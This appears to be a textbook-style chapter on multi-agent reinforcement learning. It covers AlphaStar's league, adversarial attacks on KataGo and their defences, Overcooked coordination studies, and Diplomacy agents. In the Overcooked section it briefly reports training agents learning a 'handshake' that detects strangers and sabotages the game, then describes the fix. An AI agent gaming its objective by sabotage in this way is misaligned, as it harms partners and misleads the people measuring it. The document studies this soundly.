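For the first problem they built a league of agents. Three main agents, one per race, learned to beat every opponent. Three main exploiters trained against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no member of the league could handle. All twelve regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the pool of opponents, which grew to almost 900 players in 44 days. After each copy, main exploiters went back to the imitation network and started a new search. They only had to beat a main agent, not play well in general.

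A main agent $A$ met a frozen opponent $B$ with probability

$$\Pr(B)=\frac{f(w_{AB})}{\sum_C f(w_{AC})},\qquad f(w)=(1-w)^p,$$

where $w_{AB}$ is the share of games that $A$ wins against $B$ and $p$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Take $p=1$ and three opponents that $A$ beats 95%, 80% and 30% of the time. It then plays them in about 5%, 21% and 74% of these games. Under uniform sampling, a rare strategy that beats the agent would be one opponent among hundreds, and the agent could ignore it at little cost to its average. The weighting pushes training towards the worst case.

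In the project's internal tests, plain self-play produced an agent with almost the same general rating as the mixed scheme did (1,519 points, compared with 1,540). But the self-play agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions averaged 46%, versus about 70% for the alternatives, a difference that the ratings alone would not have shown.

The public test took place on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official matchmaking service, against people who had agreed to take part. DeepMind developed the playing conditions with professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher. AlphaStar saw the map through a movable camera view, as people do, though it could pick targets outside that view more accurately than they can. It could carry out at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. Processing and network delays added about 110 milliseconds between seeing and acting. Training did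 not include this delay, so there was a small physical difference between training and the public games.

The final version played 30 games with each race and earned ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835. All three ratings are at Grandmaster level, the top division, and above those of 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe.

AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so opponents did not know whom they were playing and could not prepare. In the notation of the first section, this kept $m_t$ close to empty. Anonymity makes the rating comparable with a human's, but it also removes the opportunity to find an exploit. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not directly measure how AlphaStar would fare under repeated play.

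### The attack on KataGo

In a test of Go agents, somebody looked for exploits far more persistently than a weekend visitor could. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and try to control more of the board. A player captures an opponent's connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it.

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. At 64 visits per move it is already better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to find an opponent that could beat KataGo without being good at Go.

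Their adversary was a network that started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers could therefore run KataGo on any position, but they never saw its weights. Because an adversary that always loses learns slowly, the team started it against early versions of KataGo. As it improved, they moved it on to later versions and then gave KataGo more search.

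The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by exploiting a scoring technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules used, a few stray enemy stones can cancel the points for a whole territory. The adversary got KataGo to pass while such stones were still on the board. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until the result could no longer change. This defence stopped the first adversary completely, and they trained a second one against the patched program.

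The second adversary exploits a real error in how KataGo judges the game. It induces KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, typically around a small group of the adversary's own stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does nothing to save the ring. Its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

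Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo only somewhat. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

This adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. The loop includes one of the strongest Go players there is, although some researchers had argued that such loops should fade as players of a game like Go become very strong.

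Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and the team's Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games. Playing without computer help on an online Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection to the team. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically any opponent. He beat both KataGo and the similar program Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

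A match in July 2026 shows how strong KataGo is against ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him as saying that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He lost the first game after KataGo's second move upset a month of preparation, then won the next two. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he still could not say with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently with that head start. Pelrine, a researcher who knew one trick, could give KataGo nine stones and still win, but he faced a different version with different settings, so the two results are not directly comparable.

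### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written ring positions. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a network trained this way, even when the network used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained program, and the adversary won 47% of games when the program used 4,096 visits per move.

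Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence at a later stage and tested two more. In the second, they alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. Each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, which then trained against the improved defender. For the third, they trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods, might learn a rule for judging groups that fails on large rings.

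They then trained new adversaries against all three.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
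| After nine rounds | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary, which used less than 5% of the defender's computing, had almost no success once the defender searched more. But none of the three defences withstood an attacker that could adapt. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then forbids it to take one back. No defender had been prepared for this. The ring attacks are more worrying because the defenders had already encountered so many rings. To a person, the variants look alike and are equally easy to stop, but the defended programs learned to handle each variant and then failed on the next.

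Several strong Go programs share the weakness, and all of them use convolutional networks and were trained by self-play. Because the transformer, which has no convolutions, has the weakness too, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar's league did.

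*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents for the fighting game Street Fighter. League training and a related population method made agents harder to exploit than an agent trained in the single-player game. But a new opponent trained against each frozen agent eventually beat that agent more than half the time. Although Street Fighter differs from Go and the training was much smaller in scale than AlphaStar's, the results show that league training does not by itself produce an equilibrium.

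### Average performance and the worst case

An agent's win rate against the public is an average over the opponents who happened to play, much as the table-tennis robot's return rate depended on which balls people hit. Suppose an agent wins 99.4% of ordinary games but only 5% of games against opponents who know an exploit. If one in a thousand opponents knows it, the overall win rate is 99.3%, a difference too small to detect in a public trial. If the exploit spreads to half of all opponents, the rate falls to 52%.

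Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited its ring weakness before they did. After they published it, other people used ring attacks to beat a variety of top Go programs. A high win rate therefore does not imply robustness, even when it comes from years of use and the agent is far better than any human.

Some weakness was bound to exist, since perfect play in Go is out of reach, so it is more useful to measure how hard a weakness is to find. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure robustness partly by how much computing an attacker needs. This can overstate robustness, since an attack may fail only because the attacker was not good enough. In their nine rounds, three intermediate defenders seemed to resist attack, but the final adversary beat all of them, even with heavy search. The earlier adversaries had stopped improving.

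Defenders of such agents can argue that the weaknesses hardly ever matter in ordinary play, and KataGo's first three years support this. The argument holds as long as $\varepsilon$ stays small, which depends on the opponents' motives and opportunities. A student who reviews games with KataGo has no reason to trick it and loses little if it misjudges a ring, but anyone who finds a trading program's blind spot can make money from it repeatedly. Access also matters. Wang and colleagues needed a copy of KataGo that they could play millions of moves against in private, whereas the public had OpenAI Five for four days. But keeping a program private is only a partial protection, since Pelrine's trick also worked on programs that the adversary had never trained against.

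AlphaStar's ladder rating depends on opponents not learning which agent they are facing, and DeepMind had difficulty ensuring this. During the midpoint evaluation, AlphaStar lost its anonymity after 50 games, and the team stopped the test while the rating was still rising. For the final version, the team spread the games over several accounts.

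## Cooperation with strangers in the game Overcooked

An agent that plays an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game loses nothing when its opponent makes an unexpected move. But when the players share a score, a partner's unexpected move can lower it for both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points because it assumes the person will play optimally, but the person makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the branch that leads to 8 points if the person then makes the best move. The person makes the other move, and the team gets 1 point, the lowest possible score.

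To measure how much this matters, they built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of it.

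Researchers have mostly used the same five kitchens since. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. Asymmetric Advantages puts each cook closer to different jobs. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks, and neither can finish a soup alone. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop around a central counter. Counter Circuit is a longer loop, where passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

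### Two good conventions that do not mix

In Coordination Ring, two cooks stay out of each other's way if they circle in the same direction, and either direction works. This table gives invented figures for the number of soups a team delivers in one game.

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes clockwise | 10 | 0 |
| Agent goes anticlockwise | 0 | 10 |

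Suppose agent A trains with a copy of itself, and both happen to go clockwise early on. If either then tries the other direction, they collide, so both keep going clockwise. Agent B trains separately in the same way and ends up going anticlockwise. Each agent delivers 10 soups with its own copy, but A and B together deliver none. Both conventions are Nash equilibria, but an agent scores well only with a partner that has learned the same one.

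Carroll and colleagues mention a convention that is much stranger than a walking direction and that no person would guess. Agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable.

Cross-play exposes such conventions by pairing agents from separate training runs. For $n$ agents, the gap between self-play and cross-play is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J(\pi_i,\pi_i)-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}J(\pi_i,\pi_j),$$

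where $J(\pi_i,\pi_j)$ is the average team score when agent $i$ plays with agent $j$. If half of a large group of agents goes each way round the ring, the self-play average is 10, the cross-play average is about 5, and so is the gap.

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. Because it needs no people, it has become the usual test of zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner from the first encounter. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that high cross-play scores don't guarantee cooperation with people. If the agents from every run learn to walk clockwise around the kitchen, their cross-play scores are perfect, but a person who walks anticlockwise still gets stuck.

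*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) offers an early way to stop agents from relying on labels that a stranger would not share. If the colours in a card game are interchangeable, training can shuffle them for one of the partners, so that a private meaning for "red" no longer helps. But the designer has to specify these symmetries, and an Overcooked kitchen has few clear ones.

### Training with a model of people

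Carroll and colleagues used recorded human play instead. They hired people online to play in pairs and kept 12 to 17 long games per kitchen. They split these games in half and used behavioural cloning to train a network on each half. They used one network as the agent's training partner and kept the other, the "proxy human", only for testing the agent. Both networks sometimes got stuck walking into the other cook, so the team added a rule that made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

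The human-aware agent then learned by reinforcement learning with the cloned player as its partner. AlphaStar's human regularisation instead used a cloned player to constrain the agent's own moves. In most kitchens the Overcooked agent had to begin with self-play, because if it started with a competent partner, it learned to let that partner do all the work.

The team compared the human-aware agent with a self-play agent and an agent from population-based training, in which three agents trained with one another and mutated copies of the best replaced the worst. Both of these agents delivered plenty of soup when paired with agents like themselves, but with the proxy human they struggled even to match a cloned player. The human-aware agent did much better with the proxy and came closer to the highest achievable score, which the team estimated by training another agent directly with the proxy.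 However, this test favours the human-aware agent because its training partner and its test partner are nearly identical, with the same network design and the same source of data.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with only one of the three agents. The human-aware agent scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. Its overall lead was statistically significant but smaller than when the agents played with the proxy.

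Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by adapting to the agent. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept taking the same route to the serving counter even when a person stood in the way. People noticed this and stayed clear, but the human proxy did not adapt. A fixed proxy can therefore make an agent look worse than it is. People who learned KataGo's habits, by contrast, used them to beat it. Some of the difference may also have arisen because the team improved its training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations.

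The researchers also discarded 41 of roughly 300 games. In some, the person did nothing or the recording was too short. In many others, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see where it would break. With these games included, the lead over self-play is just short of significant (p = 0.06 instead of 0.01), while the lead over the population agent remains significant. The discarded games came fairly evenly from all three agents, so removing them probably didn't favour any one agent. But people outside a study also block machines to see what happens, and an agent for public use would have to cope with that.

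The human-aware agent may instead have succeeded because the cloned player it trained with was erratic and exposed it to a variety of situations, whether or not that player resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but most later methods rely on variety and use no human data.

### Inventing a crowd of partners

Fictitious co-play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, has two stages:

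1. Train 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random starting weights, and save three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained.
2. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent to cooperate with partners drawn at random from them.

Partners trained from different starting weights follow different conventions, and the saved versions of each partner provide a range of skill levels without extra training. Because the partners never change, the new agent has to adapt to them.

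The agent cooperated much better when its training pool included less skilled partners. With a model trained to imitate human players, the full method averaged 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the pool held only fully trained partners. With an untrained partner that acted at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents in random order. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup, and people preferred that agent to every other. Recordings of the games suggest two possible reasons. People stood still much of the time, which the partner a self-play agent trains with hardly ever does. They also used both pots about equally, as the fictitious co-play agent did, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

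One of the beaten agents was trained with a cloned player, as in Carroll and colleagues' method. That cloned player had learned from half of only five human games per kitchen, which is less data than Carroll and colleagues used. Training with invented partners therefore worked better than training with a small amount of human data, but this leaves open how it would compare with a large amount. Human data also had a benefit that the score didn't measure, because people liked the agent trained with a cloned player better than one trained in a population, though they delivered about as many soups with each. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) tries to combine the benefits of invented partners and human data by fitting a generative model to simulated partners and then adjusting it with a limited amount of human play.

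### Making sure the partners really differ

Thirty-two training runs might all find the same convention. Some methods push partners to choose different actions, but two cooks who take different routes to the same pot are different only in a trivial way. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, count two conventions as different when they fail together. They train partners one after another, and the $n$th partner maximises

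$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*)+\beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is whichever earlier partner works best with the new one. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers, and $J_M$ is explained below. With the invented ring figures and $\alpha=1$, suppose the first partner goes clockwise. Another clockwise partner would earn 10 − 10 = 0 from the first two terms, while an anticlockwise one would earn 10 − 0 = 10.

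Rewarding incompatibility encourages agents to cheat by using what the researchers call a handshake. A cook might open the game by putting a plate in a strange place. If its partner is a copy of itself, the partner picks the plate up and they play normally. If the partner ignores the plate, the cook recognises it as a stranger and sabotages the game. The pair then scores badly even though both follow the same basic strategy.

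The term $J_M$ removes the incentive to sabotage. Some training games begin with a random mix of moves made with the copy and moves made with the stranger, then switch without warning to the copy alone. The team score counts from the switch onward, so a cook that sabotages after a missed handshake hurts its own score. In a small test game on a balance beam, a player stepped off the beam in 16% of cross-play games without this term and in none with it.

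In Coordination Ring, 25 people averaged 3.68 with an agent trained on these partners, 2.48 when the training left out $J_M$, and 2.08 with a self-play agent. With an expert human partner, the average was 3.25.

Sarkar and colleagues also estimated which of the eight trained conventions people followed. Of the 25 people, 20 most often followed the first, which is the one that plain self-play finds. The self-play agent still had the lowest score. A clash of conventions is therefore unlikely to be the main reason it did badly with most of these people. It probably did badly because they did small things it had never seen. This evidence is indirect, because the estimate comes from games with the better agent and fewer than half of the recorded moments clearly matched any convention.

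### Partners who want something else

Every partner so far, skilled or not, learned from the game's score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduces a kitchen where this causes problems. The cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away. All the self-play partners learned to cook only onion soup, and so did the fictitious co-play agent trained with them. When its partner started a tomato soup, this agent added onions and made the soup worthless.

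Their remedy is to give each invented partner a private reward,

$$R_w=w\cdot\phi(s,a_1,a_2),$$

where $\phi$ records events such as picking up an onion or serving a soup, and $w$ is a list of random weights. One partner may gain points for tomatoes and lose them for onions. It trains alongside a second agent that pursues the ordinary score. The researchers repeat this for many draws of $w$, discard partners whose event counts are nearly the same, and train the final agent to earn the ordinary score with those that remain. People who played with it scored higher than with the rival agents and rated it the most helpful.

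Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing can be explained by some private reward. The proof doesn't cover people who change their play in response to the agent, as people did in Cramped Room. In practice, the method also covers only preferences about events that its designers thought to list.

### Many kitchens, one partner

Carroll and colleagues had also suggested training a single agent to work in any kitchen, which might force self-play to find the general habits that people use. Jha and colleagues ran this experiment six years later. Their agent trained only with copies of itself, but in a new kitchen each time. The kitchens came from a generator that can produce up to $1.16\times10^{17}$ solvable layouts. At 10 million steps a minute on one graphics processor, the agent's 3 billion training steps would take five hours.

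A simpler game shows why this could help with new partners. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points when they stand on different green squares. If the squares are fixed, agents trained by self-play learn a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with an agent that learned the opposite. When the squares and the starting positions change every time, a rule about up and down helps little. Agents trained this way reached 0.931 of the maximum reward with strangers on a layout they had never seen, while a perfect player who adapts to its partner would reach 0.955.

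The cross-environment agent had never seen Overcooked's five standard kitchens. Yet in cross-play, where agents are paired with partners they did not train with, it beat agents trained specially for each of those kitchens. The specially trained agents scored zero in 100 other new kitchens.

Eighty people then played 200-step games in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. They scored more with the cross-environment agent than with fictitious co-play, but less than with E3T, a specialist that trains with a partly randomised partner and learns to predict the partner's actions. In the questionnaires, however, people rated the cross-environment agent the best at adapting to them, the least frustrating and the most enjoyable. It also had the fewest collisions. Jha and colleagues think its pairs may have delivered fewer soups because it gave way readily, even to people with poor plans.

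### The plates on the counter

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, including the human-aware one. They found that a person could make the agents fail in Cramped Room, the easiest kitchen, by putting plates on several counters. Everything needed for the next soup was still within reach, but the agents stood in corners or kept picking up an onion and putting it down again.

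The agents had never seen a plate on the wrong counter because their training partners never left plates there, so the problem was unfamiliarity rather than a conflict of conventions. To find out how much of the self-play gap comes from unfamiliar situations, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in the usual way and ten with varied starting positions. They repeatedly paired agents in the varied group, saved every tenth moment of those games, and used these as starting points for further self-play. Different agents never trained together in these paired games, so they could not develop a shared convention.

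| Kitchen | Usual training: own copy | Usual training: strangers | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had no gap. In Forced Coordination, varied starts nearly closed the gap. In Coordination Ring, they doubled the score with strangers, but a gap of 71 points remained, 60% of the original. This kitchen has two equally good directions, so real conventions probably explain part of the remaining gap. The saved moments also came from games with the same agents that later served as test partners, so the method is better for diagnosing the gap than for preparing agents to play with unknown people.

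Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. It still tests whether an agent can cope with unexpected situations, which matters because real people leave plates in odd places. But a high score is weak evidence that an agent can work out an unfamiliar convention, and many of the methods described above became known for their results in this game.

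Their replacement, OvercookedV2, makes communication necessary. Cooks see only nearby squares, and only one of them can see which soup to make. In one kitchen, this cook can press a button that shows the other cook the recipe, for a small penalty. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing signals, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter. They score 154 with copies of themselves and −55 with strangers, since wrong soups lose points. Fictitious co-play does best with strangers in this kitchen, at 46. Another kitchen has no button, and the cooks have to build a shared code during the game from whether each delivery succeeds. No method averaged more than 6 with strangers there. All these scores come from pairs of AI agents. It would be useful to know how well people do with strangers in the same kitchens, because some of the tasks may be hard for anyone.

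### Changing the partner and the kitchen together

A household robot would meet new people in new kitchens. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked, nearly all of which vary only the partner. Their method combines fictitious co-play with cross-environment training.

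In the first stage, they train separate self-play agents, each across many generated kitchens, and save early, middle and late versions of each agent. The final pool holds 18 partners from six agents. In the second stage, they freeze the pool and train a new agent, the cooperator, with a random partner in a random kitchen each time.

Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without much success. Zhang and colleagues added a prediction task to help the network cope with so much variety. A recurrent network condenses the game so far into a list of numbers, $z_t$. One part of the cooperator uses $z_t$ to choose its action $a_t$, and another uses $z_t$ and $a_t$ to predict the next state. Training maximises

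$$\mathbb{E}_{m,\pi_p}\big[S(\pi_c,\pi_p;m)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $S$ is the team score of cooperator $\pi_c$ with partner $\pi_p$ in kitchen $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction task. The next state depends on what the partner does as well as on the cooperator's own action. To predict it well, $z_t$ has to contain information about the partner.

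The first test of the method was a foraging game with two goals, where two players earn points only while both stand on the same goal. Every method worked with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved. Self-play across many goal positions handled new positions well but lost points with a new partner, so varying the goal positions had not prevented conventions from forming. When both the partner and the positions were new, this version of self-play scored about half as much as the combined method.

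The first-stage partners in Overcooked also kept different conventions, even though all of them had trained across many kitchens. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. This is the clash shown in the payoff table, and agents can learn from it in the second stage.

The cooperator also learned to adapt to its partner's skill. When one pot needs one onion and a nearer pot needs two, the cooperator tends to drop its onion in the nearer pot if its partner is well trained, relying on the partner to bring the other. With a poorly trained partner, it more often fills the pot that needs only one, so that at least one soup gets cooked. Its internal estimate of skill, $z_t$, loosely matched how much Overcooked experience people reported. Zhang and colleagues caution that $z_t$ captures broad skill more than a partner's specific intentions.

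For the human study, 73 people were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and each was assigned to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. After a tutorial, everyone played one 200-step game with each of six kinds of agent, in random order. The new method scored significantly higher than the other five, and people found it more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the others had trained specifically for these two.

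The comparison did not include E3T, which had outscored the cross-environment agent with people in the same two kitchens in Jha and colleagues' study. People also did not play with a version of the new agent that lacked the prediction task. Removing the task clearly lowered scores in cross-play, but it is unknown how much of the new agent's advantage with people depends on it.

### What a few short games can establish

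At the speed Strouse and colleagues used, 200 steps last 40 seconds. That is long enough to test zero-shot coordination, since a first encounter is by definition short. Having the same people play with every agent in random order also makes the comparison fair. In all four studies that tested plain self-play with people, the proposed alternative beat it.

The scores are harder to interpret. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played 60-second games and scored lower than AI pairs, which the paper attributes to differences in experience with Overcooked. A beginner is learning the game and how the partner plays at the same time, and one score can't separate the two. A high score doesn't prove cooperation either. In the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit kitchens, one cook can make soup alone, so a fast agent can do well by working around its partner. *Beyond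 Partner Diversity* (2026) therefore used kitchens where solo routines are not enough, and tested teams of three as well as two.

Seventy-three games per agent are also too few to reliably catch rare failures like the stalling over plates, which could happen in one game in 25 and still not show up. The participants had no particular reason to put plates in odd places. People who test the agent's limits are the most likely to find such a failure, but Carroll and colleagues removed those people's games from the main analysis.

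Playing only one game with each agent also leaves no time for a partnership to develop. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) followed pairs over repeated games of Overcooked. Pairs of people improved as they worked out a shared strategy, while pairs of a person and an AI scored about the same throughout. People in the mixed pairs tended to take over the deliveries and leave the onions to the agent, but this made no visible difference to the number of soups.

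## Negotiation and alliances with people in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a mixed-motive board game, in which players have to cooperate to gain ground but only one of them can win. It falls between Overcooked, where two cooks share one score, and Go, where the two players have exactly opposite interests.

In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power in the years before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them are supply centres. Everyone starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and a player who holds 18 centres wins. Each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its position, move, ferry an army across water, or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. A lone attacker cannot dislodge a lone defender, so players usually need someone else's support to advance. Before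 each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and no rule obliges them to keep their promises. In the "no-press" version, players cannot exchange messages and can signal only through their moves.

If nobody reaches 18 centres, the game ends in a draw. Under a common scoring rule, a player with $C_i$ centres then gets $C_i^2/\sum_j C_j^2$. A player with 10 centres gets 34% if three others hold 8 each. Seven equally good players average one seventh, or 14.3%.

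### Why an equilibrium does not protect one player among seven

The scores add up to a fixed total, so Diplomacy is zero-sum. But the guarantee that an equilibrium policy never loses on average holds only in games with two sides.

An equilibrium policy can lose to an alliance, as a small invented game shows. Three players each secretly point at one of the other two. If two of them point at each other, each gains 1 point and the third loses 2. Otherwise nobody scores. Pointing at random is an equilibrium because, if the other two point at random, a player gains 1 point half the time and loses 2 a quarter of the time, which averages zero whichever way that player points. But if the other two agree beforehand to point at each other, the third loses 2 points every round, and no policy can prevent it. An equilibrium ensures only that no player gains by changing policy alone, and here two players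 changed together.

Diplomacy also has many equilibria. A supporting order works only if it names the exact move the ally makes, so allies need shared conventions, as the cooks in Overcooked do. An agent that has learned different conventions from its allies can do badly. Games with more than two players don't always have this problem. Self-play also produced an agent that beat professionals at six-player poker, perhaps because poker offers few chances to cooperate.

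*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested both cases with an agent called DORA, which learned entirely by self-play. On each turn, one network proposes plausible orders for every player, and a second estimates how good the resulting positions are. The program uses these estimates to work out an approximate equilibrium for that turn, and both networks then learn from the result. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders, so the program also tries small changes to combinations that already look good.

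In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. (It still had weaknesses. An opponent trained specially to beat it won about 90% of games, much as the adversary had beaten KataGo.)

In the seven-player game, the team placed one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot, in the table below, is an earlier program built on records of human games.

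| One agent | Six opponents | Its average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| Agent that began by imitating people | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that began by imitating people | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below an equal share among programs that played like people, but those programs did far worse among copies of DORA. Even agents from two training runs of the same method could not work together. The results suggest that DORA had learned to play well in an equilibrium that people don't use. But all the players in these seven-player games were programs, and DORA's first reported test with six people came a year later.

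### Keeping a policy close to human play

An agent that starts by imitating people can drift away from human play as it learns. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, prevented this with human regularisation. Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that a model of human play gives to action $a$, and let $Q(a)$ be the action's estimated value. The agent chooses $a$ with probability

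$$\pi(a)=\frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}.$$

The positive number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the anchor, the pull towards human play. This policy maximises the expected value minus a penalty,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a)-\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)},$$

where the second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy departs from the human model.

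Suppose that in some position people hold their army 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, so $\tau=(0.9,\,0.1)$, and that holding is worth 1 and attacking is worth 2. At $\lambda=1$ the weights are $0.9e^{1}\approx 2.45$ and $0.1e^{2}\approx 0.74$, which give probabilities of about 0.77 and 0.23. The agent attacks more often than people do but still usually holds. At $\lambda=0.2$ the weights are $0.9e^{5}\approx 134$ and $0.1e^{10}\approx 2{,}203$, and the probabilities become about 0.06 and 0.94. The two actions are equally likely at a $\lambda$ of about 0.46. If an action has zero probability in the human model ($\tau=0$), the agent never takes it, however valuable it is.

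In Diplomacy, the value of an order depends on what the other six players do. The program therefore applies the formula to every player, recalculates the values against those predictions, and repeats. It also assumes that players differ. A high $\lambda$ describes someone who follows habit, and a low one describes someone who calculates. The agent, Diplodocus, draws $\lambda$ for each player from values between 0.0001 and 0.1 when it predicts a turn, and after the opening turn it chooses its own orders with 0.0001. The anchor thus has much more influence on what Diplodocus expects from others than on its own choices. In AlphaStar, by contrast, the anchor to human play served mainly to make learning faster and exploration easier. (Researchers have also used such anchors to keep driving policies close to human driving.)

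A simpler approach is to train an agent to do as well as possible against models trained to imitate human players, as Carroll and colleagues did in Overcooked. The team also built such an agent, called BRBot, but it can learn to rely on blunders that these models make and real people rarely do.

### Diplodocus against people

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. Players knew that one of their opponents was a program but not which one. They had five minutes per turn. The organisers paid them by the hour so that nobody had a financial reason to collude.

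| Agent | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank among 43 participants with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

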